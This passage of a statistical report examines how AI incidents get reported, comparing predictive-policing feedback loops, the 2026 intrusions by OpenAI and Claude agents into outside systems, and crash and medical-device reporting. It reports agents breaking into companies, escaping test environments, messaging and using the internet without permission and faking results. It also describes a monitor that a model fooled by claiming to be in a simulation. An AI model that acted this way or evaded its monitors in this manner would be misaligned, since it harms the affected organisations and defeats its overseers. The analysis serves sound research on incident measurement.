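| 10% for system A, 5% for everything else | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5%, doubled by a wave of attention in year 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The table omits the estimated level of risk because it is wrong under every rule. Even in the top row, where all the ratios are correct, the estimated risk is a twentieth of the true risk.

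Stable but unequal reporting gives the right trend here only because severe incidents make up 5% of the total in both years. If their share fell from 5% to 2.5%, the estimated ratio would be 0.54, and the analyst would conclude that the system had improved more than twice as much as it did. The trend among severe incidents alone would still be correct.

The bottom two rows show biases that affect different comparisons. If journalists consistently pay more attention to system A than to system B, comparisons between the two are wrong, but A's trend over time is right. A one-year surge in attention to AI as a whole distorts the trend but not a comparison between A and B within that year. An analyst who suspects one of these problems can use the comparison that it doesn't affect.

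Nobody knows in advance which years will have a wave. Suppose each year has a 50% chance of a wave that doubles the reporting probability from 5% to 10%. In half the runs, both years have a wave or neither does, and the estimate centres on the true value of 0.8. It centres on 1.6 in a quarter of runs and on 0.4 in another quarter. The usual 95% interval then contains the true value slightly less than half the time, and again a larger record would not raise that share.

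Reports can also set off waves of further reports, as when one news story prompts other users to come forward. Some crime forecasters use a model that could describe this. It divides crimes into "background" events and "offspring" that earlier events set off, as an earthquake sets off aftershocks. If each recorded incident led directly to an average of 0.5 more, and those led to others in turn, the record would double. The yearly totals would also vary by twice as much as the Poisson formula gives for a record of that length, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true ratio only about two thirds of the time. The estimated ratio would still be about right if the effect was equally strong in both systems or years.

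The assumption that severe incidents are more likely to enter the record also needs testing. US crime figures suggest that it is often true but not always. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites a national survey in which victims or others reported 61% of aggravated assaults and 38% of simple assaults to the police, but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. AI incidents that involve shame or a fear of lawsuits could follow the same pattern. If 2% of minor incidents and only 1% of severe ones entered the record, A would have 19 expected records and B 39.5. The ratio of 2.1 would be close to the true 2, but A's 100 severe incidents would produce only one expected record.

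### When inspectors follow the reports

So far, the record has not influenced what people look for. But a regulator with few inspectors may send them to the products with the most reports, and whatever they find then goes into the same record.

Suppose two chatbots have the same use and the same risk, but press attention has led to 60 incident records for one and 40 for the other. A regulator makes 100 inspections a year, divides them in the same proportion, and finds on average one incident per inspection with either product. The inspections therefore add about 60 records for the first chatbot and 40 for the second each year, which keeps the estimated ratio of their risks near 1.5. The 95% interval for that ratio narrows from 1.01–2.24 at the start to 1.33–1.69 after ten years, although the two products are equally safe. If the regulator instead sends all its inspectors to the product with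 more records, the estimated ratio rises from 1.5 to 4 in the first year.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) studied this loop by simulating an officer who visits one of two areas each day. The chance of choosing an area equals its share of all recorded crime, and the officer adds any crime discovered there to its record. The researchers showed that if both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of visits depends only on the initial records and on luck, so the officer never learns that the rates are equal.

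If the crime rates differ even slightly, such as 10% and 11%, the share of visits to the area with more crime eventually approaches 100%, but this can take a very long time. If visits start evenly split and we ignore chance, that area's record would have to grow about 2,000-fold before it received two thirds of the visits. When the risks are this close, the more practical danger is that an early gap persists.

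The loop can run much faster when old records lose their influence. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, using estimates of drug crime there and dropping 1% of past records each day. The area with more crime should have received 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the model moved towards sending every patrol there.

Reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the police are. If residents' reports and police discoveries have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives a long-run share of about 60%, fairly close to the correct figure. This assumes that residents of both areas report the same fraction of crimes. Akpinar and colleagues examined what happens when they don't, using a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá that measured both crime and reporting in each of 19 districts. They simulated crimes and removed the unreported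 ones at each district's own rate. To keep other errors small, they then made forecasts with a model much like the one that had generated the crimes. The predicted hot spots moved away from districts with high crime and low reporting, towards districts where people reported more. The simulation didn't feed patrols back into the data, so unequal reporting was enough to misdirect the police even without the loop.

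Real crime data produce a less regular pattern. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore under eight combinations of conditions, with 20 runs of each. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, two had 75% and three had 87.5%. These diminishing returns should dampen the loop, but policing still became more uneven between neighbourhoods in all eight combinations with PredPol, a commercial forecasting system. It became more uneven in six with a simpler method that mapped the past month's crimes, and in three with a version of that method that used a longer history.

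The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes the researchers included. When they gave PredPol only aggravated assaults, its predictions shifted towards Black neighbourhoods, but with all crimes they shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most conditions. Similarly, system A looks twice as risky as system B on severe incidents but half as risky on the true total. An AI regulator's choice of which incidents to count could therefore determine which company its inspectors visit.

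The Baltimore results provide little information about unequal reporting, because Semsar and colleagues gave every crime the same 40% chance of being reported, whatever its type or neighbourhood. They also treated the city's crime records as a complete list of crimes. They acknowledge both limits.

Ensign and colleagues propose a remedy that discounts the crimes police discover in an area by how often they visit it. If an area receives 90% of visits, the system ignores 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. Both areas then contribute in proportion to their crime rates, and in the Oakland simulation the share of patrols settled near the correct 56.7%. For the two chatbots, it would be enough to separate the inspectors' findings from the public's reports and divide the findings by the number of inspections. Sixty incidents in 60 inspections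 is the same rate as 40 in 40, but an outsider can calculate these rates only if the regulator publishes the number of inspections for each product.

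## Checking the assumptions against the AI agent intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. After the case became public, AI companies searched their own records and found more incidents, some of them months old. These searches partly followed up on missing reports. They can't be used to estimate the probability that an incident is reported, because nobody knows how many incidents they missed, but they allow a rough check of some of the simulations' assumptions, such as whether a company notices an incident and how long it takes to publish one.

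### How the cases came to light

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the intrusion publicly. Its staff detected the intrusion within days, and the company published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. At that point it knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not which model they ran on, and it had reported the case to law enforcement.

OpenAI had not yet made the connection either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity, and the next day the two companies compared their investigations and found the same stolen credentials in both, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. The two announcements came five days apart and AIM's window is four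 days, so AIM could have counted the case twice.

OpenAI's announcement prompted a search at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day the company had found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems, the earliest from April. It published them on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic staff noticed some runs that the July search had left out. These included a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic published on 9 September.

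Other cases became public in different ways. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported one from its own work with Claude Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) covered intrusions that Meta and Google confirmed.

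OpenAI kept finding cases into the autumn. By mid-October its disclosure page listed 19, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The table gives the delays for the cases with known dates.

| Case | Happened | Found by | Published by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, within days; OpenAI, 19–20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | 5 and 10 days |
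| Anthropic's first three | April or later | Anthropic, 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July | Up to 4 months |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | Anthropic, August | Anthropic, 9 September | 7 to 8 months |
| Four that OpenAI added in October | June | OpenAI, three of them in August or September | OpenAI, mid-October | About 4 months |

Statisticians have a standard way to allow for late reports. Let $N_s$ be the number of incidents in month $s$, $p$ the share that someone eventually publishes, and $F(d)$ the fraction of those published within $d$ months. The number published by month $t$ should then be about

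$$N_s\,p\,F(t-s).$$

An analyst estimates $F$ from past delays and uses it to scale up the counts for recent months. This works if the delay depends on how old an incident is. In 2026 it depended mainly on when companies searched. They searched between July and September and found incidents then, whether those dated from January or June. An analyst could not have predicted this from delays observed before July, and delays observed during the search won't be representative of the months after it.

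The choice of date also changes the apparent trend. The cases surge between July and October when counted by publication date, but OpenAI's cases cluster in May and June and then thin out when counted by the date they occurred. Some of that decline may be real, since the company tightened its controls after July, but there has also been less time to search the later months for cases.

### What the law required

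None of these intrusions became public through a compulsory report. According to GovAI's policy brief of 18 September, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, breached companies, government testers and the AI firms' own announcements.

California's reporting law did not apply to the Hugging Face case. GovAI and Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, both report state officials as saying that the case fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the notice alone doesn't show that EU law required it, and nothing in that law would have made it public. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover OpenAI's incidents.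 Anthropic published its four cases after a review it had started on its own initiative.

A simulation of California's official file must therefore set the chance of passing the scope stage to zero for intrusions like this one, however honest the developer is. This makes the file a poor basis for estimating risk, since its first yearly summary could leave out the Hugging Face case, which OpenAI's chief executive called the most severe the company had seen. OpenAI itself asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

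A broader duty to report might still leave some incidents unreported. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that New York's law gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting, and recommends making reports less burdensome to file.

### Unnoticed, or known and unpublished

Matias and Zhang describe the cases that turned up at other firms as not previously "discovered or disclosed". An incident may be missing either because nobody noticed it or because someone noticed it and didn't publish it.

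Anthropic's cases belong to the first kind. Until the July review, neither the company nor the partner that built the tests knew that the test machines could reach the internet. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. These cases are a problem for the earlier example, which gave a grave incident in public a 95% chance of detection. A pedestrian notices being hit by a robot, but a company may not notice that someone has copied its data. A simulation should raise the detection value for harm to an outsider only if the outsider is likely to notice the harm.

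Outsiders revealed the clearest example of the second kind. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the company acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, which suggests that it already knew. Gizmodo reported that the company also wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents. One of the four June cases that OpenAI published in October may be similar. Forlini writes that the company didn't learn of the other three until August or September, which implies that it knew of this one earlier.

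The weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion don't fit neatly into either kind. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to related activity, and the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After a more serious incident on 5 July, the leaders in charge of the response still didn't understand what the messages meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Detection had happened in a sense, because individual employees had seen the signs, but the company did not yet know that it had an incident to disclose. A model with a single detection step can't represent this delay. It also needs a probability that the person who sees a warning sign recognises it and tells someone who can act.

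Two hypothetical companies show why the distinction matters. Each has 100 incidents, 20 of them severe, and each publishes 25. Company A notices only a random quarter of its incidents and publishes all of those. Company B notices all 100 and publishes the 25 that are least embarrassing.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe incidents published | 5 | 1 |
| Minor incidents published | 20 | 24 |
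| Severe incidents still missing | 15 | 19 |
| Extra incidents published if the company searches twice as hard | 25 | 0 |
| Extra incidents an outsider would find in the company's incident files | 0 | 75 |

Companies A and B publish the same number of cases, but only A's show the right share of severe ones. Better monitoring would help with company A, and an inspector would help with company B. An analyst who fits one reporting probability to both companies would wrongly predict the effect of either remedy.

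Unpublished and unnoticed incidents also vary differently from run to run. A simulation can reasonably draw the decision to publish separately for each incident, with a probability that depends on severity and on who else knows. Noticing is more like a single event, because one search can uncover many incidents. Suppose a company has ten incidents, each with a 30% chance of being noticed. If the ten draws are independent, the company finds three on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4. If there is instead a 30% chance of one search that finds all ten, the average is still three but the standard deviation is 4.6. A simulation of the summer of 2026 that drew noticing independently for each incident would make the burst of discoveries look almost impossible.

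### How much a search can miss

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which a Claude model then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

That is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that misses a third of such incidents would still find all four about one time in five. The known cases may also have been easier to find than the unknown ones, since Anthropic had already found them by searching transcripts. And a scan for internet access can't find harm that a model does without internet access.

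Another result suggests that searches don't miss incidents at random. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have caught three of the four incidents but missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered the most worrying. The model had repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. If monitors tend to miss the cases in which a model explains its actions most persuasively, the missing incidents will differ from the detected ones in a way that affects the risk estimate, and scaling up the number of detected incidents won't correct for it.

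Outside reviewers can reduce this problem only for what they can see. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. But Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood contractor, explained in a post of the same name that OpenAI had defined the incident as the period from 7 to 13 July. The warning signs of May and June fell outside those dates, and the public account of them comes from OpenAI's own report.

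METR's later work on Anthropic allows a direct comparison of public and withheld evidence. In October it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the company's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR had seen examples omitted from the public version, and they led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Its best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

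The withheld examples were missing not at random, since they supported a different conclusion from the published ones. This can happen without any intention to mislead. A company might withhold an example to protect its security or a customer, and if such examples also tend to show weak monitoring, the public will get too favourable a picture. The evidence is a single comparison at one company, and METR gave a judgement rather than a measurement, so it can support the direction of an assumed bias but not its size.

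### Why the first count can't be divided by the later one

*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 26 September based on unnamed sources, stated that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. This figure may not be the true total, so the published cases divided by it may not give the reporting probability. OpenAI has published 19 cases and Anthropic four, so a total of 30,000 would imply a reporting probability of less than 0.1%.

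The figures count different things, however.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic) | Claude models breaking into real outside systems during security tests |
| 19 (OpenAI's page) | Cases of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI chose to publish |
| 44 (METR) | Agents from major developers acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results |
| Tens of thousands (Axios) | Behaviour that outside evaluators would consider problematic, including failed attempts |

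METR's figure of 44 comes from The Decoder's article *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The much larger number in the Axios report includes some tests in which the companies were trying to make a model misbehave, and most of the episodes are not known to have caused real harm. Many would therefore not count as AI incidents if an incident must involve harm or near harm, although some failed attempts might count as near misses.

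What counts as one incident also varies. Anthropic's four incidents took place in seven test runs, because four runs attacked the same target. Greenblatt puts the number of agents involved in the Hugging Face case at about 1,200, but everyone counts it as one incident. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that one of six cases OpenAI published on 16 September involved 27 separate model-written summaries. Another covered uploads in both October and January, which may be why Fried and Sabin date OpenAI's earliest case to October, while Forlini gives January as the earliest on the page.

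Suppose that 1% of the 30,000 episodes involved harm or near harm, and that a typical incident comprised ten such episodes, giving a total of 30 incidents. If 12 of the 23 published cases met the same definition, the reporting probability would be 40%, about 500 times the first estimate. These assumptions are invented, and the true probability could lie well outside the range between the two estimates. A reporting probability is meaningful only if the total includes every recorded incident and the analyst counts recorded and total incidents by the same rule.

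The classification of an incident can change over time. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of model alignment, but by September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned. An analyst keeping a list of misalignment incidents would probably have left all three out at first and added them later, so the list would have grown even though no new incidents had occurred.

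Changing the denominator can have a far larger effect. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2 per 100,000, while four in 481 million transcripts is less than 1 per 100 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of about 2,500 between July and September because the second search covered many transcripts in which an intrusion was never likely, such as logs of tasks unrelated to security. Neither figure measures the risk to ordinary users, because Anthropic was testing the models' ability to attack and had turned off safeguards that its products have.

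The same caution applies to the figure of tens of thousands. Mills notes that AI companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a small rate produces a large count. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments, which would mean 15,000 attempts in a million such runs. But Anthropic had designed those tasks so that the model couldn't solve them without escaping. A company that ran more tests of this kind would record more incidents, and might well be safer as a result.

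### The dismissals at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's new disclosure process, any employee can flag a suspected case, and one who is overruled can take it to senior leadership. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Fried and Sabin describe the process as voluntary, so employees' willingness to speak up could strongly affect what becomes public.

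On 9 October, three weeks after announcing this process, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

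If they are right, employees have become less likely to flag incidents, and the drop may be largest for the gravest cases, where an employee has the most to lose. But their fear doesn't show how many reports are missing, and estimating that would require a comparison with the period before. OpenAI published four more cases in the week after it announced the dismissals, but this doesn't settle whether reporting has fallen, because it had found at least three of them by September, when the researchers' dismissal was not yet public.

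Later totals will be hard to interpret as well, because several other things changed at about the same time. In September OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models, which reduces exposure. It also blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, which should reduce risk, and extended its monitoring, which should raise the chance of detection. Suppose a company used to have 40 incidents a month and published half of them. If new controls cut incidents to 20 a month and better monitoring raised the published share to 60%, it would publish 12 a month instead of 20, a 40% drop even though it was reporting a larger share of its incidents.

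A better test would compare the monthly number of cases flagged by employees with the number flagged by automated monitors. Dismissals may frighten employees but have no direct effect on monitoring software, so if the monitors stayed the same, a drop in employee flags relative to monitor flags would be evidence that the dismissals had deterred reporting. OpenAI could publish both numbers without revealing details of the cases.

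## Checking against crashes and medical devices, where reporting is compulsory

Some AI incidents become public through compulsory reports, unlike the AI agent intrusions of 2026. In the United States, companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles, and certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. These rules make disclosure far more likely, but companies can't report incidents they never notice, and neither rule requires them to count how many times their products are used.

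### What vehicle companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, first issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company must report a crash on a public road if the vehicle's automation was on during the crash or at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The reporting deadline runs from the day the company hears of the crash from any source, even if it hasn't confirmed the facts. A late or false report can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

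| | Automated driving (the system does all the driving) | Driver assistance (the driver must stay attentive) |
|---|---|---|
| Report within five days | Death, hospital transport, airbag deployment, a tow, or a struck pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | The same, except for a tow |
| Report the following month | Other crashes with damage above $1,000, or with any damage if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Nothing |

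Before June 2025, companies with automated driving systems had to report almost any contact. Now, for example, they don't have to report a crash in which another car hits an automated vehicle and causes less than $1,000 of damage and no serious consequences, according to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley.

Crashes like that made up much of the earlier record. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. The automated vehicle was stationary in 429 of them, and the researchers judged 368 of those too minor for a police report. A crash count that spans June 2025 could therefore drop sharply even if no vehicle became safer.

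The order works best for vehicles whose sensors send the company data on every bump. Drivers own most vehicles with driver assistance, and the manufacturer may never hear of a crash unless the owner reports it and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's page on the data, warns that a manufacturer with advanced data links may report more crashes than one without them simply because it learns of more of them. Suppose two manufacturers each have 1,000 reportable crashes, and one learns of 95% of them and the other of 20%. Both comply fully, but the first reports 950 crashes and the second 200. The order mainly improves disclosure of crashes that manufacturers already know about, so it does little to correct this difference in detection.

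NHTSA does not ask companies for mileage or fleet size under its crash-reporting order. Several organisations proposed changes to the order in 2026, and the agency replied in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it would keep the current form for now. It said the order is meant to give early warning of safety defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that collecting mileage would change the order's focus and add to the burden on companies.

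The self-driving car company Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites 170.7 million Waymo miles without a human driver by December 2025. Other companies publish little or nothing, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate only for a company that chooses to publish its mileage. A company with a high crash rate has less reason to publish, so Waymo's rate may be lower than the industry's.

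### Putting both sides on the same scale

Police statistics on human drivers leave out many crashes. Some crashes cause too little damage to meet the legal threshold for reporting, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. Drivers also fail to report many crashes that meet the threshold. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that over half of US crashes in 2019, including about a third of those with injuries, were not reported to the police.

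Whether police record a crash also depends on who is hurt. *Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) collects studies from several countries that compare police and hospital records. In Hong Kong, police records covered nearly 60% of crashes that required hospital care, but only about a third when the victims were children or cyclists. In Scotland, 45% of hospital admissions for road injuries were missing from police records.

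Comparing the recorded crash rates of self-driving cars and human drivers is accurate only if the same share of crashes is recorded for both, and researchers have tried several ways to make the shares equal. One is to add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total. Waymo's researchers did this in a study of 7.1 million miles and found that its cars had a police-reported crash rate 55% lower than that of human drivers. A second is to compare only crashes that rarely go unreported, such as those with serious injuries or airbag deployments, but there are few of these. A third is to use insurance claims instead of police reports, but insurers' data aren't widely available.

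Teoh and colleagues instead reduced the automated vehicles' crash total. They started with 1,692 federal records, which described 977 separate incidents because companies often filed several reports on one crash. They removed incidents that happened on private land, that involved a human driving, or that were not crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. They then read the companies' written accounts of the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the car. If no two of the three researchers agreed, all three discussed the case.

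Only 159 crashes (22%) passed, including 79 that the researchers marked "maybe". Of the 159, 64 involved a Waymo without a human driver, over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). Both rates exclude motorways, where driverless Waymos didn't yet operate.

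The table uses the same study to show the effect of correcting only one side of the comparison. Before the researchers judged which crashes were police-reportable, Waymo had 372 driverless crashes, or 7.44 per million miles. The right-hand column assumes that exactly half of human drivers' crashes go unreported.

| Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | Human crashes in police records (4.06) | All human crashes, if half are unreported (8.12) |
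|---|---|---|
| All Waymo crashes in the federal file (7.44) | 1.83 | 0.92 |
| Waymo crashes a person would report (1.28) | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Without correction, Waymo's crash rate appears 83% higher than that of human drivers. Adding minor crashes to the human total makes Waymo's rate 8% lower than the human rate, while removing them from Waymo's total instead makes it 68% lower. Making both corrections makes it 84% lower, but this comparison is wrong because it counts minor crashes only for human drivers.

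The 8% and the 68% both come from attempts to count human and Waymo crashes on the same basis, and they differ so much because of very small crashes. Waymo's sensors register contacts that a human driver might not notice or remember, so even doubling the human total probably leaves out most such contacts. The two methods would agree if only 17% of human drivers' contacts reached the police, because 17% of Waymo's crashes passed the researchers' test. The 68% is the better estimate, but it depends on the researchers' judgement of what a reasonable person would do.

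Two checks suggest that Teoh and colleagues may have been slightly too strict about what counts as reportable. First, the federal data list police involvement for 16% of the 577 crashes they judged not reportable, 42% of the possibly reportable ones and 68% of the reportable ones. That makes about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted, although they take the percentages as a sign that their count is, if anything, too high. Second, a language model that applied a similar test to the same kind of reports, in a study described below, classed 27% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with their 22%. If Waymo's count of 64 reportable crashes rose in the same proportion, its rate would still be 61% to 64% lower than the human rate. Waymo would need about 203 reportable crashes to match human drivers.

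The 68% could instead understate the difference, because a reasonable person might report more faithfully than real drivers do.

The difference between Waymo's rate and the human rate also varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it was based on two Waymo crashes. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there gives a reduction of 67%, so where Waymo drives has little effect on the total. The result applies only to Waymo, up to the end of 2024. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate for Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors that stopped driverless service in October 2023, because they had its 41 reportable crashes without a driver on board but not its mileage.

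### Comparing the mix of crashes

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) does not need the missing mileage because it compares the mix of crash types among automated vehicles and human drivers, so it could include every company that files reports. If 5% of one group's crashes involve a single vehicle and 10% of the other's do, the ratio of shares is 0.5, but this doesn't show which group crashes more often.

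Jang began with 3,773 filings and removed duplicates, events in parking lots and cases without confirmed automation, which left 2,668 separate crashes. A language model then classified the crashes by type from the written accounts. Further exclusions left 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026. Only 828 of them date from 2021 to 2024, the years covered by the national sample of police-reported crashes that provides the data on human drivers.

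Because companies must report much smaller events than those the police record, Jang used two definitions of a reportable crash. The first requires at least a minor visible injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. The second is a written version of the reasonable-person test, applied by the language model. Jang accepted a difference between automated and human driving only if it held under both definitions and several variants of them.

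| Crash type | Share among driverless vehicles, relative to human drivers | Held throughout? |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle turns across another's path | 0.23 to 0.46 | Yes |
| Single vehicle | 0.19 to 0.56 | Yes |
| Reversing | 10.3 if any tow counts; no cases left if only the other vehicle's tow counts | No |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 2.2 if any tow counts; 0.34 if only the other vehicle's tow counts | No |

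The single-vehicle result is the more reliable of the two. The federal form has separate fields that identify these crashes, and a check against them found that the language model caught every one but wrongly included some others. Correcting for this makes the automated vehicles' share even smaller. Human drivers who hit a pole with nobody watching may also be especially likely to drive away. If so, police data understate the human share, and the real difference is larger still. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile but 68% fewer crashes overall, which makes its single-vehicle share roughly half the human one. This confirms the result only partially, because both studies use the same federal file.

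The result for turning crashes is less certain because no field on the form confirms which crashes were of this type. Jang calculated an upper limit by counting every crash with another vehicle in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. The automated vehicles' share stayed below the human share in the unweighted comparisons, but not after Jang weighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which automated vehicles drive.

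### How a compulsory record can mislead

The reversing and sideswipe results changed because of how companies handle their vehicles after a crash. A driver usually calls a tow truck because the car won't run, but a robotaxi company may tow a vehicle with almost no damage because a sensor needs recalibrating or the vehicle isn't allowed to continue under company policy. Among the 2,450 incidents, Jang found 791 in which only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which only the other vehicle was. Damage probably doesn't explain the difference, since the automated vehicle was usually the one hit, often while standing still.

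If any tow counts as a sign of severity, 1,052 of the incidents (43%) meet the minimum, compared with 384 (16%) if only a tow of the other vehicle counts. An analyst who treated tows the same way as in human crash data would therefore find 2.7 times as many severe crashes, and the excess would largely reflect company policy.

The written accounts have the opposite problem, because they leave out signs of severity that other fields on the same form contain. The language model classed some crashes as not reportable because the account never mentioned the fact that should have qualified them:

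| Fact recorded in another field | Crashes with this fact | Classed as not reportable because the account omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 241 | 18 (7.5%) |
| Airbag deployment | 112 | 20 (17.9%) |
| Police involvement | 512 | 237 (46.3%) |

These percentages are minimums, because an account that omitted the airbag could still qualify by mentioning an injury. Anyone who judges severity from the text alone will therefore count too few reportable crashes. Teoh and colleagues avoided part of this problem by treating every crash with an airbag deployment in the federal data as police-reportable, whatever the account said.

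Companies write these accounts themselves, and their wording can affect who seems to have hit whom. According to the recorded points of contact, the automated vehicle struck the other one in 26 crashes. The language model, which had only the written accounts, classified just seven of these the same way, despite instructions to ignore fault and consider only the contact. Jang therefore used the contact fields to study rear-end crashes. Among those that met the minimum severity, automated vehicles struck another vehicle about 0.12 times as often as they were struck, compared with a ratio of 1 for human-driven vehicles.

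Police crash reports also omit facts selectively. Rafe and Das used a screening program and a language model to search 5 million crash narratives in Texas for mentions of pregnancy. Each year, they found at most 3.09% of the pregnant drivers they would expect from the state's birth figures. Officers mainly record a pregnancy when it matters at the scene, and the odds of a mention were 21.7 times as high when the driver was injured. A simulation should therefore allow facts to be missing even from reports that are filed, at a rate that depends on how bad the harm was.

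Injury comparisons are also complicated by robotaxis that crash with nobody inside. Of Waymo's 64 reportable driverless crashes, 31 involved an empty vehicle. In Jang's data, 28% of driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. The figure was 44% for driverless vehicles with passengers, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap. Empty vehicles are a real benefit to a city that wants fewer injuries on its streets, but only the comparison with occupied vehicles is relevant to a passenger deciding whether to get in. Even that comparison is imperfect, because trips with passengers may follow different routes at different times.

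### AI medical devices

The FDA collects reports on medical devices in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers, importers and facilities that use the devices, such as hospitals, must report certain events. Health professionals, patients and consumers may report voluntarily. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would probably cause either if they happened again (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). The usual deadline is 30 days, or five if the danger to the public calls for urgent action.

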